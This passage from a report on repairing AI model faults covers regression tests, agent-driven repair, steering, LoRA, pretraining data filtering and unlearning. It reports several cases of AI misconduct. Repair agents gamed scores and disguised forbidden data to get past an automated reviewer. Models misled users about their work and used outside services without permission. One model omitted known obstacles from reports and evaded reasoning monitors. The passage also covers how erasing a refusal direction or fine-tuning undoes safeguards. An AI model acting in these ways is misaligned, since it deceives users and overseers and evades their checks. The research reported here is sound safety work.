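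OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares the two versions on other subjects. The October version did better in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content but slightly worse on extremism, where acceptable answers fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. It resisted known jailbreaks slightly better. On about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These losses are small compared with the gain for people in crisis, and OpenAI did not say whether the mental-health training caused them, but they show why a developer has to test far outside the area it set out to repair.

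### Automating the repair

Chen and colleagues studied whether AI agents could find such repairs themselves. They chose ten faults, including flattery, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and invented claims, and mostly used open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and read one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

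The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five tests of the fault. For each test $b$, the score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three tests with a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

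The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had not been told about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer that trains only on the conversations in a complaint may therefore teach the model to handle little beyond those conversations.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for comparison. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

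The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to a commercial repair. It used an early version that had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 ran the search, this time changing only the training data. It had to address all ten faults together, because fixing one can worsen another. Its best result scored 65% on an automated audit of those faults, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is somewhat inflated because the search had optimised for that audit. Anthropic's full programme also covers much more than the ten faults.

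None of these models was in service, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a later update might undo them. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they disguised forbidden training data to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Automation could make repairs much cheaper, but only for faults that someone already knows how to measure, and the developer would have to protect the tests from the agents.

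### When the model itself misbehaves

Most classifiers look for harmful content, which works against misuse because the user is asking for something dangerous. A fault in the model's own conduct may produce no harmful text. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, and the agent might skip a failing test and report that everything passed. The request is innocent and the report looks honest, so a monitor could catch the lie only by comparing the report with a log of what the agent did. Blocking the account would punish a user who did nothing wrong. A list of forbidden subjects wouldn't cover the problem either, because the same habit could appear in accounting or chemistry. Sandboxes and approval rules can limit the damage, but reducing the habit itself usually takes training.

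After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, and had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised actions. It also said new training techniques had made Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained the model so that the serving system could adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk, an ability that only training could provide. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and how it behaves towards a user when its search tool is broken.

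OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* summarises an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to The Wall Street Journal. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and gave up on tasks less often. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking permission, even using outside services when this could be risky. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting with difficult tasks, both of which OpenAI wanted the model to do. Rewarding persistence can teach a model to exceed its limits, just as rewarding users' approval can teach it to flatter them.

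The shelving did not necessarily waste the pretraining, because OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6. It also released smaller models from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

On 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes another system-level control, Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks inside OpenAI and can stop them.

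Training had not fully removed the reporting problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI is investigating why. It compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, so the finding does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the cancelled model. The new models were also easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. The regression tests therefore worked, although thezvi considers the repair only partial.

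GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore represent a decline, since tests become easier to see through with each generation. That is an inference, but it weakens any before-and-after comparison, because if a model behaves better when it notices a test, a repair can look successful and change little in ordinary use.

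### Steering and add-on weights

A developer can also alter a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights untouched. In activation steering, engineers run the model on dangerous requests that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, and average the activations at one layer for each group. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, $v$, that points from answering towards refusing. When the model is serving users, the software adds some multiple $\alpha$ of this list to the activations $h$:

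$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering changes the activations, which a probe only reads. The software can set $\alpha$ separately for each request, so a developer could steer only when a probe raises a flag. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model behaves as before, and if it is too large, the model refuses harmless requests or writes nonsense. Each new snapshot generally needs its own $v$, for the same reason that it needs its own probe.

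Steering can also remove refusals. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in the open-weight chat models they studied depended largely on a single direction in the activations, and that erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents combined edits to this direction with safety fine-tuning to make models resist jailbreaks.

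For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a steered version of Claude. Anthropic had amplified an internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. The demonstration showed that a hosted chat service can run with altered activations, and how easily steering affects unrelated answers.

An add-on weight file stores a small trained correction that the software combines with the original weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much narrower tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with a width of 16 together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The developer trains only $B$ and $A$, using the same examples or preferences as in an ordinary repair run. The file changes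 the model's behaviour, so it needs the same regression tests, but the developer can remove it without reloading the original weights.

Companies already use such files in products. Apple Intelligence runs a model of about 3 billion weights on the phone and loads different add-ons for tasks such as summarising and proofreading. Microsoft used the same method to add image and speech input to a model in its Phi-4 family. These add-ons provide functions rather than repair safety faults. OpenAI's accounts of its GPT-4o and GPT-5 repairs mention neither steering nor add-on files. A safety add-on would suit a hosted model best, because anyone running an open-weight model could leave the file out.

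## Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training, steering and add-on files change what a model does with its knowledge, but they leave most of it in place. To build a model that can't explain how to make a virus more contagious, however anyone asks, a developer can try to keep the explanation out of the training text, which has to be decided before training starts.

### From a forbidden subject to a new model

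The developer first has to define the subject. "Biological weapons" is too vague for software to act on, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers on topics such as dual-use virology, meaning virology that could help either a vaccine maker or an attacker. A further 66,360 papers on general biology showed what to keep. The forbidden papers are a proxy, close to weapons work but fairly harmless themselves. (Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is not the O'Brien of the 2023 toolkit for withdrawing models.)

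Next, a keyword filter that takes little compute screens every document, in this case about 410 million web pages. The team had a language model extract technical terms from the forbidden papers and kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers coming from forbidden ones. About 92% of the pages contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In a test, the filter caught 98% of the forbidden documents, but when the test included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

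A stronger filter, a small classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checks the documents that the keywords flagged. Most of the forbidden training examples were scientific papers, so the team also had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. The classifier processes a long document in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold. The team set that threshold very low, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text.

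The developer removes the rejected documents and trains a model from scratch on the rest. In some versions, the team replaced the rejected documents with ones that the keyword filter had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the training data still contained about as much science.

### Why it can't be added later

Each step of pretraining adjusts the weights that the previous steps produced, so a document read early on influences every later adjustment. Its effect spreads through the finished weights and mixes with the effects of the other documents. To get the weights the model would have had without that document, the developer has to repeat the run.

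Filtering is much less effective when it starts partway through pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) varied the starting point across a series of models and found that filtering from 40% of the way through was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer that discovers a danger near the end of pretraining has therefore already lost much of the benefit of filtering, and after release filtering can no longer help that model. The alternative for existing weights is unlearning.

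Adding knowledge to a trained model is much easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model for the public, then teach a copy the missing subject for trusted users, without repeating the whole training run. Filtering therefore lets a developer decide later who should have the knowledge, whereas without it the developer can only restrict access to what the model has already learned.

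### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web pages, then another 50 billion in a final stage with more science and more question-and-answer text. The total computation for one model, with $P$ weights and $D$ tokens, was

$$C = 8.32\,P\,D \approx 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

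arithmetic operations. Building the most expensive version of the filter and running it took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83% as many. About half of that went on generating extra examples for the classifier, and less than a third on screening the documents.

Filtering's share looks larger in chip time. The filtering run used 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 that training one model took. The share is presumably larger because filtering used its chips much less efficiently. Better engineering would probably close much of that gap, and a developer can reuse a filtered dataset for several models.

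The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model is never shown the choices together and is scored on which answer it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

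| Training text | Multiple choice, weapons-related | Harder version | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They kept some advantage on multiple choice, which may come from remaining test-taking tricks. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points, so the difference between them was probably due to a lack of knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

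General ability hardly changed. The apparent gains in the last two rows come mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and scores on that test also jumped after the unrelated multiple-choice practice. These gains are weak evidence that filtering improves a model, but the table gives little reason to think it does broad damage.

### Trying to teach the model what it missed

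Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the team tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. It trained the models on the papers that the filter had removed for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. The best of these that the team tested was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid much of the circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

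O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it could run it for longer. They expect obtaining good training text to be harder, since the collection of papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This would hinder a government much less than a lone amateur.

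The team also mixed biology documents full of deliberate errors into the final stage of training, expecting them to make the truth harder to learn. These documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related questions, perhaps by making the models familiar with the vocabulary.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of papers the filter was meant to exclude, each question came with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well, as the unfiltered model did, because they could still understand facts they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, even with both, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstracts.

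### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents wastes text. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella once, a document filter has to discard the article or let the mention through. Rathi and Radford, whose affiliations include Anthropic and Stanford, filtered individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They counted diagnosis, treatment, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health or psychiatry.

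The researchers first needed labels for single tokens, which hardly anyone has. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate signals, and used a language model to identify the medical signals from written descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these signals were very strong, and labelled its neighbours if the signals were present but weaker. This labelled whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" as well as keywords. They then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over the pretraining text.

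They tried two ways of handling a flagged token. With masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford compared them by the compute that filtering wastes. Let $L_0(C)$ be the error of an unfiltered model in predicting medical text after training with compute $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the error of a filtered one. They find the smaller amount of compute, $C_0$, at which the unfiltered model does equally badly:

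$$L_0(C_0) = L_f(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token removal, meaning the filtered model knew roughly as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is rough because compute varied by only about two orders of magnitude across the models, so it probably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one tested.

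The filtered models also did badly in ways people would notice. They scored close to chance on medical exam questions. After training as chatbots, the token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly between 10 and 20 times less often, depending on which of the paper's two figures is used. When asked how adults get botulism, one listed bullying and social media as causes.

Filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered scores on questions about biology, a neighbouring subject, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, it reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so removing those documents needlessly discarded the other half.

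Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry, that a model ignorant of a danger can't learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the models trained on data with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

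The two papers' results on resistance to fine-tuning differ more than their headlines suggest. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover medical knowledge as a model that had undergone unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* reported an advantage of more than tenfold for document filtering, but it used different baselines, a different subject and a different measure. It is therefore still uncertain how much protection document filtering adds.

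*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that filters out medical text and, between ordinary training steps, also adjusts the weights to make the model predict such text worse. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical articles. Like filtering, this adjustment has to happen during pretraining.

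### What developers say they filter

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they filter harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies avoid revealing their pretraining methods for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

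Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to spot harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, was the most accurate in tests, but running it on an entire pretraining corpus cost too much, so Anthropic used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. In a medium-sized model, filtering lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the score lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. Anthropic found no significant loss in prose, code, maths or natural science.

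That is a modest effect, partly because the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small classifier's findings slightly raised the model's weapons-related score instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents they had tested the combined filter on differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on test documents alone and also has to train models on the filtered data. The post doesn't report that any released Claude model used the filter.

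Other developers vary in how much they disclose about filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future training. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Later researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how much the filter had achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

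Statements this vague do little to help outsiders judge whether a developer has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Publishing the list of filtered categories, the share of text removed, and the scores before and after filtering would reveal little to competitors and nothing dangerous.

### Losses to biology and medicine

The most common objection to filtering is that it makes the model less useful to scientists and doctors. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "neutrophil degranulation", a normal immune response. A filter based on keywords alone discards any page with two such terms, so it removes much ordinary medical text. The test results understate this loss, especially for virologists. The team measured knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics because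 they overlap with the forbidden subject.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that better filters can't solve the problem, because dangerous and harmless knowledge share the same vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. It proposes leaving the dangerous sentences in the training text with a special marker in front of each, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns which answers to refuse. However, jailbreaks or fine-tuning that removes the refusals can still expose this knowledge, which is what filtering is meant to prevent.

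A better reply is to serve specialists separately. A developer could give approved users the copy that Rathi and Radford suggest, which is also taught the removed material, or a database of that material, since filtered models use supplied information well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the database for hosted models, where the developer controls who can reach it. A database would be cheaper than maintaining two models, but looking things up may not replace the understanding that a researcher wants from an assistant.

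Anthropic is studying an alternative to filtering, called GRAM, but hasn't applied it to any Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method, or any other, to separate cleanly. This is probably more true of chemistry or hacking than of specific facts about particular viruses. For instance, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good program.

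### Mistakes, and subjects that filters can't reach

Every filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, because a large enough model can still learn the harmless material from what is left, but performance drops somewhat on everything.

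O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these weren't consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, which a model can learn only from a few sources, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with anything can develop from almost any text. On that reasoning, filtering would not have prevented the flattery in GPT-4o.

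The same methods can remove things that people ought to know. *Position* (2026) warns that keyword filters work well for deleting particular facts or historical events, and that someone who manipulates public text can influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. This risk is a reason to publish what a filter removes, but only a weak reason not to filter out instructions for weapons, because a censor can build a keyword list without help from safety researchers.

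### Whether the results hold at the frontier

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones developers sell. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few that a search tool puts in its prompt. Their fine-tuning results hint at this, because attackers needed fewer tokens, relative to pretraining compute, to restore the filtered knowledge in larger models.

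O'Brien has written that the positive results are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and he wants public research on larger models. In the same online discussion, a commenter argued that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very clever, because a good chemist can work out things that aren't in any textbook. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. In another post, he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, even though attackers can still supply the missing information.

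The evidence is strong enough to expect filtering to slow down an amateur using a model of moderate size. Nobody has published evidence on whether this holds for a frontier model that can plan experiments, and the companies that could run the test disclose the least about their pretraining.

### Looking it up

Modern assistants search the web, which brings back the weakness that the abstracts exposed, because a filtered model can explain a paper if it can find it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could find the paper too, so the model adds little. That is right for a single fact but less convincing for a method scattered over 40 papers, because the model can help find, understand and combine them.

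Rathi and Radford argue that filtering could make the monitors on a hosted service more effective. A model that lacks the knowledge has to reason through the subject step by step or fetch it from outside, and either gives a classifier more text to examine. The filter would be redundant if the monitors seldom failed, since monitors good enough to catch this would also catch an unfiltered model. But jailbreaks have got past every classifier system that testers have attacked for long enough. The redundancy argument doesn't apply to open or stolen weights, which the developer can't monitor, though an attacker can use a search engine to look for the missing knowledge.

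## Unlearning as a substitute for data filtering

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model with a short further training run. If this worked, the developer would get the effect of data filtering without pretraining again, and could release the result as an ordinary new snapshot.

Researchers judge an unlearned model against the model the developer would have had by filtering the training data perfectly from the start. The unlearned model should answer as the filtered model would, lacking knowledge of the dangerous subject but remaining competent at everything else. It should also be as slow to learn the subject if someone trains it further. By 2024, researchers had methods that came close to matching the filtered model's answers, but slow relearning has proved much harder to achieve.

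### How the methods work

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make dangerous text (the "forget data") less likely, the reverse of normal training. This soon damages the whole model, so a variant called gradient difference also trains normally on harmless text (the "retain data").

Gradient difference has no natural stopping point. A model can always make a passage less likely, so the training keeps pushing after the model has stopped producing the passage, and the damage spreads. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the push. As Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, set it out, training reduces this quantity on the forget data:

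$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

As in preference training, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the model's current and initial probabilities for a text. With $\beta$ set to 1, the quantity starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely. Because it can't go below zero, making the text even less likely barely lowers it, so training then has little further effect on the text's probability.

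Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to scramble what the model computes internally when it reads dangerous text. They pick one layer and train the weights to reduce a total with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget part}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain part}}$$

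Here $h(t)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's list for the same token. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The list $u$ is a fixed random direction of length 1, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies.

The forget part is large while the activations for dangerous text are far from $c\,u$, so training pushes them all towards that one large, meaningless target. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in an early layer makes it hard for later layers to process them. The retain part starts at zero and grows if the activations for harmless text drift from their original values. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain part.

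A made-up layer with only two activations shows the balance. Let $u$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ be 10, so the target is (6, 8), and let $\alpha$ be 100. A token from a virology paper has activations (1, 0), so the forget part is 25 + 64 = 89. Suppose one training step moves those activations a fifth of the way to the target, to (2, 1.6), which lowers the forget part to 57. The same change in the weights also shifts a token from an encyclopedia article from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.2). This makes the retain part 0.13, which $\alpha$ multiplies to 13, so the total falls from 89 to 70. If the encyclopedia token had moved by 0.5 in each entry, the penalty would have been 50 and the total would have risen to 107. Training therefore favours changes that affect the activations on dangerous text much more than those on harmless text.

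The result resembles activation steering, but the weights themselves produce the shift, so the serving software needs no extra step that someone could leave out. RMU also takes little compute, because Li and colleagues needed to adjust only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

### What RMU achieved in 2024

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure unlearning methods, and *Deep Ignorance* later used its biology questions as its test. One version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, while the 2024 conference version has 3,668. Academics and consultants wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

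The experts withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used these as a private test, and the models they tried scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones.

The researchers used the biology papers from which the questions were written, and selected passages on hacking from GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the forget data. The retain data came from Wikipedia. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

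| Model | Weapons-related biology | Hacking | General knowledge | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them at removing biology knowledge, left the model at 43.8% and cut its conversation score to 1.43.

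The average score for general knowledge hides larger losses in subjects close to the removed material. RMU left college biology and college computer science nearly intact but greatly reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security. Part of the reason is that the retain data were Wikipedia articles on all subjects, which give the training little indication of where harmless virology ends and dangerous virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing to mark that boundary, but RMU worked better with retain data unlike the forget data, because similar texts taught the model some of what it was supposed to lose.

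Li and colleagues also trained probes on the unlearned models' activations to look for traces of the lost knowledge. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. An automated attack jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The researchers ran the attack on just two questions, though, and acknowledged that RMU doesn't stop someone with the weights from training the knowledge back in.

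### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A low score has two possible explanations. The information may have left the weights, or the model may have learned not to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate these with a strict definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed it, the finished weights should look the same whichever year was correct. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer,

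$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment.

One test of unlearning uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Researchers have the model unlearn all of the facts, then train it on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If the knowledge is gone, this training can't restore the remaining fifth, because the facts are independent. If the model has only learned to withhold the answers, the training may lead it to give them again, including those it wasn't retrained on.

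They report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't distort the comparison. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They limited the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects. For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Guessing alone would give a rate above zero but far below 88%, so most of the information was still in the weights.

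Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail even on RMU models that people have jailbroken, so the 2024 evidence from probes doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights.

Deeb and Roger also concluded that a type of benchmark common in the later literature may exaggerate how well unlearning lasts. These benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts, then test whether a method can remove them. Deeb and Roger's own test used random names and birth years. Dangerous knowledge differs from such facts because it comes from pretraining, where many documents reinforce it.

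Other studies found that knowledge can return quickly, and even by accident. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, report that 32 steps of further training closed more than half the gap between a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, and the same model before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines why unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after further training on harmless data that contains none of it. Ideally, a model retrained without that content would not recover it. The paper identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause of the effect. A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary business documents could therefore weaken the safeguard unintentionally.

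### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can be trained to behave as if it had never seen certain data and still retain what it learned from that data. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English alone to represent a perfectly filtered model. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster because its weights still held what it had learned before.

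A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This method is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge those outputs don't reveal.

A developer that needs unlearning has no perfectly filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the bilingual model with standard methods and distilled the result into random weights. These copies relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to the filtered model. But a copy can be only as good as the model it copies. In a parallel experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU had damaged the wanted skills and left some of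 the unwanted ones, and distillation helped less.

Training a copy from random weights means training a whole new model. To reduce the compute, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged version of the unlearned model instead, in a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). They change every weight as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta\,N$$

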